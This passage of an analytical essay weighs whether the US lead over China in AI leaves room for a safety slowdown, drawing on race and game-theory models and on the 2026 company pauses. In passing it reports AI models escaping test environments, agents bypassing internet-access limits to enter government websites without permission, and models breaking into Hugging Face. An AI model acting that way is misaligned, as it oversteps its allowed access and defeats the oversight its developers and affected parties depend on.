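The weakest step is the estimate of how much distillation recovers. IFP based it partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its reasoning model R1, and ChinaTalk concedes that such evidence is scarce. Those experiments show that a small model can learn a lot from a much better one when its developer controls both and can see all the reasoning. A Chinese company training one of the world's best models on a rival's partly hidden answers might gain much less.

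Others have reached similar figures. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk puts the value of drafting as a whole at somewhat more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only part of it. It rejects the alternative explanation that Chinese companies use their chips more cleverly, because US companies can run more experiments and quickly adopt Chinese innovations. Drafting probably gives China several months, but whether that means three or eight is much less certain.

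### How drafting changes the budget

Let *k* be the share of a US slowdown that passes through to China. If *k* is 0.5, China loses half a month for every month the United States loses, so the lead shrinks by only half a month. The delay a lead can pay for is then:

(lead − reserve) ÷ (1 − *k*)

The table applies this to the earlier example, with the United States due in month 24, China in month 31 and two months in reserve. The results are illustrative and use assumed values, since nobody has measured *k*.

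| *k* | US delay | Length of the slowdown at half speed | US reaches the level | China reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 months | 10 months | Month 29 | Month 31 |
| 0.25 | 6.7 months | 13.3 months | Month 30.7 | Month 32.7 |
| 0.5 | 10 months | 20 months | Month 34 | Month 36 |
| 0.75 | 20 months | 40 months | Month 44 | Month 46 |

When *k* is 0.5, the United States can slow down for 20 months instead of 10, and it delays reaching the dangerous level by 10 months instead of 5. China also reaches that level 5 months later than it otherwise would, which gives everyone more time to prepare.

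The last row, in which China loses 15 months, is probably unachievable. If distillation is worth only about 6.5 months to China, then China can lose only about that much. After that, Chinese developers would be working independently and a US slowdown would no longer hold them back. They would reach the dangerous level by about month 37, so the United States could delay by about 11 months at most. This limit would be higher if other kinds of drafting are worth a lot to China, or if Chinese research without US help is slower than US research is now.

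Blocking distillation would not raise the limit much. It would lengthen the lead to about 13 months but also make China less dependent on the US pace, so *k* would fall towards zero. With two months in reserve, the United States could again delay by about 11 months. The same 6.5 months can count as extra lead or as a slowdown passed on to China, but not both. Blocking distillation would still be safer, because the United States would have the longer lead before it slowed down and wouldn't have to guess at *k*.

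The United States could lose its lead by guessing *k* wrong. If it assumes that *k* is 0.5 and works at half speed for 20 months, but *k* is really zero, it reaches the dangerous level in month 34, three months after China.

Even if *k* is high in the long run, it may be low at first. A Chinese company seven months behind can still learn from everything US companies have released. The United States might therefore use up a good part of its lead before China slowed down noticeably.

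Published measurements would be slow to show how much the lead had shrunk. If the United States started seven months ahead and worked at half speed for ten months while China kept going at full speed, China would end up two months of normal progress behind. But the United States would have passed China's level four months earlier, because it had been moving at half speed. A backward-looking measure like Epoch AI's would therefore show a four-month lead, even though China could reach the current US level in two months.

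### What safety rules cost

Ordinary safety rules would slow US companies far less than this. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, looks at bills that require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass deaths. He estimates that testing would cost perhaps $25 million, about 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delays and added complexity would bring the total to around 1 percent of training costs, and he allows another 1 percent for rules that campaigners might ask for next. This would reduce a tenfold US compute advantage to about 9.8-fold, a loss of about three days at IFP's conversion rate.

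Rohit Krishnan replies in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that a company cannot keep safety work separate from its other work, because people have to coordinate, wait for approval and worry about the law. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but Krishnan thinks it burdens the business by far more than that. He accepts that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

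Krishnan's objection matters because friction slows research every month, whereas Alexander counts an added cost per model. If rules made US research 10 percent slower and China didn't slow down at all, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year, and the five spare months would last a little over four years. That loss is significant, but it leaves plenty of time to change a bad rule, unless AI starts to speed up its own development. Neither writer has measured how much friction the rules cause.

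### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk examines two larger measures and concludes that the United States could probably take either without losing its lead.

One way to slow down is to limit what companies put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects this to use up a sizeable part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If US companies gave up half their compute, a 16 to 1 advantage would become 8 to 1, and by IFP's conversion the expected lead would fall by a little over three months. It would fall no further as long as compute grew at the same rate in both countries. If US companies were instead held to a fixed cap, the lead would keep shrinking as China added chips.

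But if halving compute uses up only three months of the lead, that is because it doesn't slow capabilities very much, so it also postpones the dangerous level by only about three months.

The other measure would let companies keep building models but make them wait longer before releasing them. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less progress to copy. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap to hold steady or widen. US companies would lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese rivals.

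Delaying releases would give companies more time to test models and defenders more time to prepare for misuse. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, because the most capable models would still be running inside the companies, as OpenAI's were when they broke into Hugging Face. The benefits of delay also depend on keeping unreleased models secret.

### Compute as the real advantage

Parrack argues that the United States can accept a slowdown even if it loses some of its research lead, because it would keep its larger advantage in compute. He wants companies to slow their research while still deploying AI throughout the economy. Lennart Heim made a similar argument in April 2025, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. He compared chips to factory equipment. A country with few production lines can still make an excellent product, but not in large numbers. He expected Chinese models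 to match US ones that year. They didn't on Epoch AI's index, but his point about compute doesn't depend on that forecast.

More compute can also speed up research. Parrack estimates that a leading US company with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could match the Chinese company's pace with part of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. An advantage that large should widen the US lead by almost a month every month, but the lead has averaged seven months since 2023 and has not grown steadily. Either the advantage is only now appearing, as AI takes over more of the research, or drafting has cancelled most of it.

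Parrack adds that a slowdown may not use up much time. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misconduct by its agents. A company that moved more carefully might avoid some of these interruptions.

He considers three objections:

- **China might pool its compute while US companies can't.** That would help China, but perhaps not enough. According to Hindustan Times, each of the US technology giants has more computing power than all its Chinese competitors combined. A company with a quarter of US compute would still have more than twice as much as a united China if the national ratio is 9 to 1.
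- **Export controls might fail during the slowdown.** This is the most serious of the three, because the whole argument rests on compute. Astral Codex Ten cites an IFP calculation that one proposed relaxation of chip sales would cut the US advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about two. At two to one, compute would produce a lead of only about three months.
- **The United States might fall behind by accident.** If a US company really could work 1.9 times as fast, it would make up a two-month deficit in a little over two months. But its government would first have to notice, and China might reach something dangerous in the meantime.

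The US advantage in compute makes a slowdown safer if the United States protects that advantage first. Letting China buy or rent large numbers of advanced chips would reduce it far more than the safety rules that Alexander and Krishnan discuss would.

### How a lead could vanish or grow suddenly

A spy who copied a leading model's weights could erase months of the US lead at once. Parrack calls that lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of it by stealing or copying. Citing 2024 RAND research, he argues that AI companies aren't on track to protect themselves from a hostile government, and he would use part of a slowdown to improve their security. Krishnan sees no sign that Chinese progress currently depends on stolen weights and notes that companies already spend a lot on protecting their weights.

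Safety rules may help protect the US lead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they secure unreleased model weights, which helps defend against spies as well as AI systems that try to escape. This is one reason Alexander isn't sure such rules would shrink the lead at all.

Theft would be especially damaging during a late pause. If a US company stopped just below the dangerous level and China stole its best model, China could continue from the same point while the US company waited. China would still need enough chips to run the model and train a successor. In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals a leading US model but never quite catches up because it lacks compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that Chinese-made chips will remain expensive and behind the best available in 2027 and 2028. A theft would immediately erase the US lead in models, but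 the compute lead would help the United States regain it.

AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress could then speed up sharply without any new chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60 percent chance that such an acceleration would compress at least three years of progress into a year or less, and about a 40 percent chance that it would compress that much progress into four months or less. These estimates come from a model that depends heavily on its authors' assumptions.

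Three years of progress in four months is nine times the normal pace. At that pace, a US company that started two months before a Chinese one could, before its rival began, make as much progress as now takes 18 months. A two-month reserve would then be much more valuable than it looks, and losing it by misjudging China's position would be a much more serious mistake. Krishnan's worry about small delays is most convincing in this case.

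A company can be vastly ahead in capability but only a few months ahead in time, as a reader's comment on Strange Loop Canon points out. A rival that reaches self-improvement a few months later but improves faster could overtake it. How likely that is may depend on compute. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats it as a central question whether researchers can find the most important algorithms with small models or need large amounts of compute to show that they work. If they need large amounts, the United States would probably pull further ahead. If small models are enough, a Chinese company with far fewer chips could make the same discoveries, and a US company that had slowed down would have less protection than its compute suggests.

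## Whether the leader would use the time to slow down

Companies decide how fast to work, and the leading US company's closest rival is another US company. The calculations so far leave this out because they treat the United States as one developer that can decide to use part of its lead for safety.

On Epoch AI's index, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Release dates explain some of these changes, because a company can lose first place by holding back a finished model. Even so, seven weeks is much shorter than the US lead over China of about seven months.

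Suppose company A is one month ahead of company B, which is also American, and seven months ahead of the best Chinese company. If A works at half speed and the others continue at full speed, B catches up after two months. The United States is then still six months ahead of China, but A has lost its lead over B. Because B is still working at full speed, A's slowdown can delay the first dangerous system by at most one month.

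Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for dangerous capabilities used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Since February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for a long US lead applies the same reasoning to countries. But if Anthropic's competitor is OpenAI, a longer US lead over China doesn't meet that condition.

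### When two rivals can both hold back

Companies in this position might still slow down without a government forcing them to. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI developed at full speed. A disaster becomes possible only once either company's AI gets ahead of safety research. It would end both companies' profits for good, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

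Each company's profits rise with its own progress, at a rate α, and fall with its rival's, at a lower rate β. Safety research moves at a fraction *g* of full speed. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant risk of disaster that would make endless racing worth exactly as much to a company as it really is. There are three cases:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race, and they can't keep up a slower pace together.
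- If it lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last, but a race in which both companies always go at full speed can't.

The thresholds differ because a rival's progress cancels part of a company's own gains. When both race, neither gains much, so a modest risk is enough to make both prefer pacing. But if a rival never slows down, a company that slows down alone gives up the full value of its own progress, so it will do this only if the risk is much higher.

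Suppose a month of full-speed progress raises a company's own profits by 5 percent and lowers its rival's by 4 percent, and safety research moves at half speed. The companies would then race if the chance of disaster was below 0.5 percent a month, or about 6 percent a year. They could stay stuck in a race at up to 2.5 percent a month, or about 26 percent a year, although both would be better off pacing. They tolerate so much risk because a disaster costs them only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that also cared about harm to society would pace more readily.

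In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that slows down gives up its head start. The company ahead either stops some distance past the safe level or moves along with safety research, while the company behind keeps going at full speed until it catches up. Then both move along with safety research. In one example, a company that slows down against a rival that never does earns only 1.5 percent less than it would by racing, but that difference is enough to make it race. The company ahead also keeps racing if safety research has already fallen too far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would take too long. Companies that put off slowing down may therefore find it harder to do so later.

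This model doesn't include China, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the US and China. A long lead over China would remove one reason for US companies to hurry, but they would still have the reason the model describes.

### Hidden progress

Pacing gets harder when companies can't see each other's progress. In a second version of the model, companies see a rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed delay. If the delay is six months and safety research moves at half speed, a company that secretly races gains a head start worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. When the risk is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. US companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so the delay is already substantial.

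Outside evaluators could shorten it. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. METR reported in November that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Rivals could not have learned this from released models. But Mowshowitz writes that evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

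OpenAI has started to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and wants to use the measure to set industry-wide thresholds. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from letting models reason at length. OpenAI also measured perplexity on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the figures.

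### How much one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies and estimates how much risk the race between them adds. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company spends 5 percent of its compute on safety and divides the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, and a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. If it arrives a year before two equal rivals, its chance rises from one in three to 55 percent.

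Gan works out how much a month's delay has to reduce the accumulated risk before a company will accept it. With *N* companies racing, the minimum is:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds (7.5 percent), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). For three companies, the first part is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, so each company accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts the sum of the monthly risks by about 8.3 percentage points. If the three decided together, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough, because they would count all of the danger instead of a third each and would gain nothing by taking the prize from one another.

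These are the results for several ways of slowing down:

| What the companies do | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race, with half their compute on capabilities | 18 months | 75% |
| One nearly stops capability research and the others respond | About 20 months for the others | 57% |
| All three halve their capability research | 22 months | 66% |
| All three slow down by up to 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
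| All three follow the best common rule, with no deadline | 69 months | 6% |

When one company nearly stops, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls only about a quarter as much as it would if all three companies followed the same rule. The company that slowed down would also take 69 months to reach the point its rivals reached in about 20, so its investors would be unlikely to allow the slowdown.

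The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. If the risk starts at 25 percent instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. Gan also assumes how fast the companies race and then chooses the strength of the competition to match, so the model can show what happens if companies race but can't establish that they would.

China is missing from this model too, but the table gives a rough idea of how a national lead and an agreement between US companies could work together. An agreement that used about four of the five months of delay that today's lead allows would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent. A 14-month lead, with the same two months in reserve, would allow a 12-month delay and reduce the chance to 47 percent. The longer lead would therefore lower the chance by another 19 percentage points, but only if all three companies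 slowed down.

In Gan's main calculations, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent when two companies race to 81 percent when four do. A country with many strong AI companies may therefore be less able to use a long lead over its rival to slow down.

Companies in the model would also slow to the common pace if they published all their findings at once, because nobody could get ahead. But Chinese companies would read the findings too, which would help China catch up, and Gan leaves this problem out of the calculation.

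### Why companies paused in 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, each time after an incident or a worrying test result. In August it paused some of its training for two weeks and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno reports that this pause directly followed a series of security breaches in which agents bypassed limits on their internet access and entered government websites without permission. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

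OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. On 1 December it was unclear whether the pause was still in force. But OpenAI released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*), so the pause evidently didn't stop it from shipping products for long.

OpenAI was also short of computing power that September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription to keep serving existing ones. When a company has too few chips to meet demand, a training pause costs it less because it can use the freed chips to serve paying customers, though it still loses time against rivals that keep training.

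Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that month that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies. Siddiqui expected the companies to have trouble agreeing on one. The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported Amodei's call for pacing, as Altman did, but their support committed them to little as long as nobody had agreed to a particular limit.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less serious. But Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that his September essay committed Anthropic to only one step it would take alone, which was to let in outside evaluators. Slowing down would depend on other companies, an exemption from US antitrust law so that competitors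 could discuss limits, and negotiations with authoritarian governments.

### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Amodei went further in his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

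Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time, but not nearly all of it.

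He also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. He wants Congress to require every leading US company to wait 60 to 90 days. Global News sees the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors, who want new models quickly.

These steps cause little delay. By Lifland's estimates, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by two months. If the delay shrinks in proportion to the wait, a 14-day wait would delay automation by about nine to 14 days, and only at Anthropic. The steps may still be valuable, since the postponement gave Anthropic time to better protect its model weights, and so the US lead, from theft.

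Outsiders also can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides when it is ready to resume and which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, since a false statement in such a document could have legal consequences. But Anthropic's latest products still came out in the weeks before it went public on 19 November. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, although investment funds also had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

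An earlier decision by Anthropic is better evidence that a company will give up a head start. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That lead was presumably over American competitors, since they were the closest. This is Amodei's own account, and delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow development. But the decision suggests that a company is more willing to be cautious when it is well ahead of its nearest competitor.

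No comparable example links caution to the US lead over China. The United States has been ahead since at least 2023, yet the pauses in training came in the summer and autumn of 2026, after AI systems had begun to break out of their test environments. The lead may have made the pauses easier, since OpenAI might have hesitated to stop in September if a Chinese company had been a week behind. But the incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses much better than the lead does, and they would be just as alarming in a country with no lead.

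Relying on incidents is dangerous, because they have to be serious enough to frighten a company but mild enough for it to recover. Anthropic's November delay was small, but it matters because the company didn't wait for another accident.

### The government's response

The US government could remove much of the problem by imposing the same limits on every company, but President Trump opposes slowing down. Trump called fears about AI a hoax within three days of Amodei's September essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. He said in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

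People who think this way have little reason to slow down, however long the lead is. If the United States would lose everything by falling behind, and slowing down makes that even slightly more likely, they will see every month of delay as a gamble. They might still accept that gamble if they thought the risk from AI itself was large, but Trump rejects that premise as well.

Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Established AI companies could gain from rules that keep smaller competitors out, so their proposals should be examined carefully. But a rule that slows the largest companies most is unlikely to protect them from competition.

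Two weeks after the essay, the government did reach an agreement with the industry. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work
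3. an outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of its board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. It could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work. If every company in Gan's model raised the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Companies would offset some of the benefit by racing harder, raising the share they use for capabilities from 50 to 75 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to about 4 percent.

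A fall from 75 to 54 percent would still be large, and bigger than the companies could achieve by halving their capability research. But the accord doesn't require them to spend a set amount on safety, and Gan's model can't predict how well the audits would work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could discuss the pace of research there. Lawyers have warned that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Gan distinguishes agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices, but doesn't claim that exempting research agreements from antitrust law would be harmless.

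### Whether a longer lead would make regulation easier

People who favour a long lead can reply that it would be useful if it made politicians more willing to regulate AI companies, even if the companies didn't slow down voluntarily. Anthropic's *2028* made this argument when it warned that governments would hesitate to regulate them if Chinese companies were close behind. Amodei made a related argument in his second essay, that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, and also doubts that China would push the frontier very far even if it caught up.

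Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, likewise thinks the West could slow AI development without losing its dominance, because China is too far behind. But he doubts this will happen, since Trump has refused. The president wasn't convinced by the size of the lead, though several people who wanted a slowdown already thought it was large enough.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from similar leads. Sacks cited a lead of six to nine months as a reason not to lose any time, while Amodei considers a similar lead long enough to allow some precautions. A longer lead would weaken Sacks's argument, since it would be harder to claim that every month matters if China were two years behind. It would do less to change the minds of people who don't think AI is dangerous, because they see nothing to gain by slowing down.

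The government might be more cautious with a two-year lead, or it might see the lead as proof that racing works. Nobody can test this directly, because the gap has never reached two years since Epoch began measuring it. A lead would be most likely to help if an incident had already convinced politicians that AI was dangerous, and fear of China was the main thing stopping them from slowing down. There were many incidents in 2026, but the president dismissed the idea that AI was dangerous.

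A law would also keep cautious companies from losing out to careless ones, which a longer lead can't do. Amodei argues that only a law can secure wide compliance. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards to solve the same problem, but Webtekno notes that, unlike Amodei, they don't suggest any way to enforce them. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days probably wouldn't require a longer lead than the United States already has.

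## What models and experiments say about the size of the gap

The size of the gap may also affect how recklessly each country develops AI. A leader that fears being overtaken may cut back on safety, while a country that is behind may either give up or take more risks to catch up. Researchers study these reactions with game theory, working out what each side would do if it pursued its own interests and expected its rival to do the same. Most of their models treat each country as a single decision-maker.

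### When the more capable side always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

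A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore measures the winner's advantage.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The laggard's expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. These payoffs are equal when:

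*s* = Δ/*e*

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. If the leader took more precautions than Δ/*e*, the laggard would do better by overtaking. If it took fewer, it would be running a needless risk, because it could be safer and still win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If enmity is 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 raises safety to 0.75 and cuts the chance of disaster to 25 percent. With a lead of 0.2, halving enmity to 0.4 lowers the chance of disaster to 50 percent, and doubling the lead instead would have the same effect.

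The lead in this model can also be expressed in months. Complete safety reduces capability by one unit, so if achieving it would take 14 months, a seven-month lead is a Δ of 0.5. With an enmity of 0.8, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.625, which takes 8.75 months. It can spend more than its lead on safety because the laggard also fears a disaster and would spend 1.75 months on precautions. If enmity were 1, the laggard would take no precautions and the leader could spend only seven months on safety.

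In this model, a wider lead never makes things worse when both sides know its size, so the model is the clearest theoretical support for staying far ahead. But reducing the winner's advantage can improve safety as much as widening the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the model to companies that promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If enmity is 0.8, the winner gives away half the prize, and the companies value donated money at 80 percent of what it would be worth to them if they kept it, the paper's formula gives an effective enmity of about 0.44. A lead of 0.2 then produces a safety level of 0.45 instead of 0.25. Without the donations, reaching 0.45 would take a lead of 0.36.

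### Whether the two sides know how far apart they are

A lead can reassure the leader only if the leader knows about it, but knowing more can also make a race more dangerous. Suppose the enmity between two teams is 1 and each team's capability could be anything from 0 to 2. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give an average chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities.

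A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner will have taken risks only if both teams are weak. When the teams know each other's capabilities, they take risks in any close race, even if both are strong.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so that in their model a higher score makes a side more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness, and when it is very high, their results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to change who wins.

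In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, open knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. Above that, openness is more dangerous. They expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. So knowing that a rival is close behind may be harmless early in a race but dangerous near the end.

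Emery-Xu and colleagues also give four historical examples, which illustrate their model but are too few to test it. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles while the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, by contrast, both sides could see how close they were. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the delayed US satellite programme higher priority, and the first US satellite followed four months after Sputnik.

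The missile case shows the risk of relying on a real but uncertain lead. Public benchmarks mostly cover released AI models, so either government could misjudge what the other has in secret. If the US government wrongly believed China had caught up, it would act as if the race were close.

### When a laggard can win by gambling

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a competitor that is far enough behind has no reason to cut corners on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) finds that this depends on whether cutting corners could still win it the race.

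The model by Stafford and colleagues has two countries and three levels of technical knowledge. In each period, a country can wait and perhaps learn more, or it can try to win by deploying either the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. A country at level three can use the technology without any risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare a race in which both countries are at level two with one in which the leader is at level two and the laggard is at level one.

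If the laggard deploys anything, it has to be a technology it has only just learned to build. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally effective version more safely. The result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with level-one technology ends the race:

- If this product is low enough, neither country deploys anything until it is safe, and the gap makes no difference.
- If it is in the middle, the laggard waits until it catches up, so parity is more dangerous than a gap.
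- If it is high, the laggard gambles, and the gap is more dangerous than parity.

Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level may not want to risk being caught cheating, and those far behind give up. Runners slightly less far behind still have a chance, but only if they cheat. On this view, a moderate lead may be more dangerous than a very small or very large one if the rivals strongly distrust each other.

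A seven-month lead in AI could easily be moderate in this sense. A Chinese system as capable as the best US system from seven months earlier would probably still be useful in a conflict, so a desperate government might deploy it before understanding it. But seven months could be a very large gap if AI had begun to improve itself quickly.

This analysis would support either helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader pull further ahead. Stafford and colleagues advise against doing either automatically, because reducing enmity may work better. Their model assumes that a country's chance of success in any one attempt depends mostly on its own knowledge. A leader with much better defences could thwart a laggard's gamble, which would make a wide gap safer than it is in the model.

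Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, also find that a medium-sized gap can have a different effect from a small or large one, but with the opposite result. They model a deal in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither very small nor very large.

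### Effort and risk-taking

In contests such as patent races, which economists have long studied, rivals usually try hardest when they are close, because a little more effort could then change who wins. If one is far behind, its extra effort will probably be wasted, so it eases off and the leader can too.

Models with luck often use this formula for the leader's chance of winning:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

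Here σ measures how much luck matters. It is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness, so a σ of 0.1 means a decisiveness of 10. At that σ, two evenly matched rivals each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and improving by 0.01 raises a rival's chance by 2.5 percentage points. At a gap of 0.3, the laggard's chance is about 5 percent and the same improvement adds only half a point, so the laggard has about a fifth as much reason to make the effort as an evenly matched rival.

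But a country that stops trying harder won't necessarily become more careful. A long-shot gamble is attractive to a country that is behind because steady work won't be enough to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people in contests often take bigger risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize.

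A laggard may also keep racing if it believes its survival depends on one technology, though Stafford and colleagues expect most countries to switch to other sources of strength before the burden of a race becomes unbearable. If the laggard can give up, the researchers expect effort and corner-cutting to peak around the point where it is about to do so, when it may still be far behind the leader.

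The argument from effort also assumes that only first place matters. A country can use AI in its factories and armed forces without having the best model, so it has good reason to keep developing AI even if it can't win. If the US had a long lead, China might therefore stop competing for first place but still build dangerous systems.

### A choice between racing and pausing

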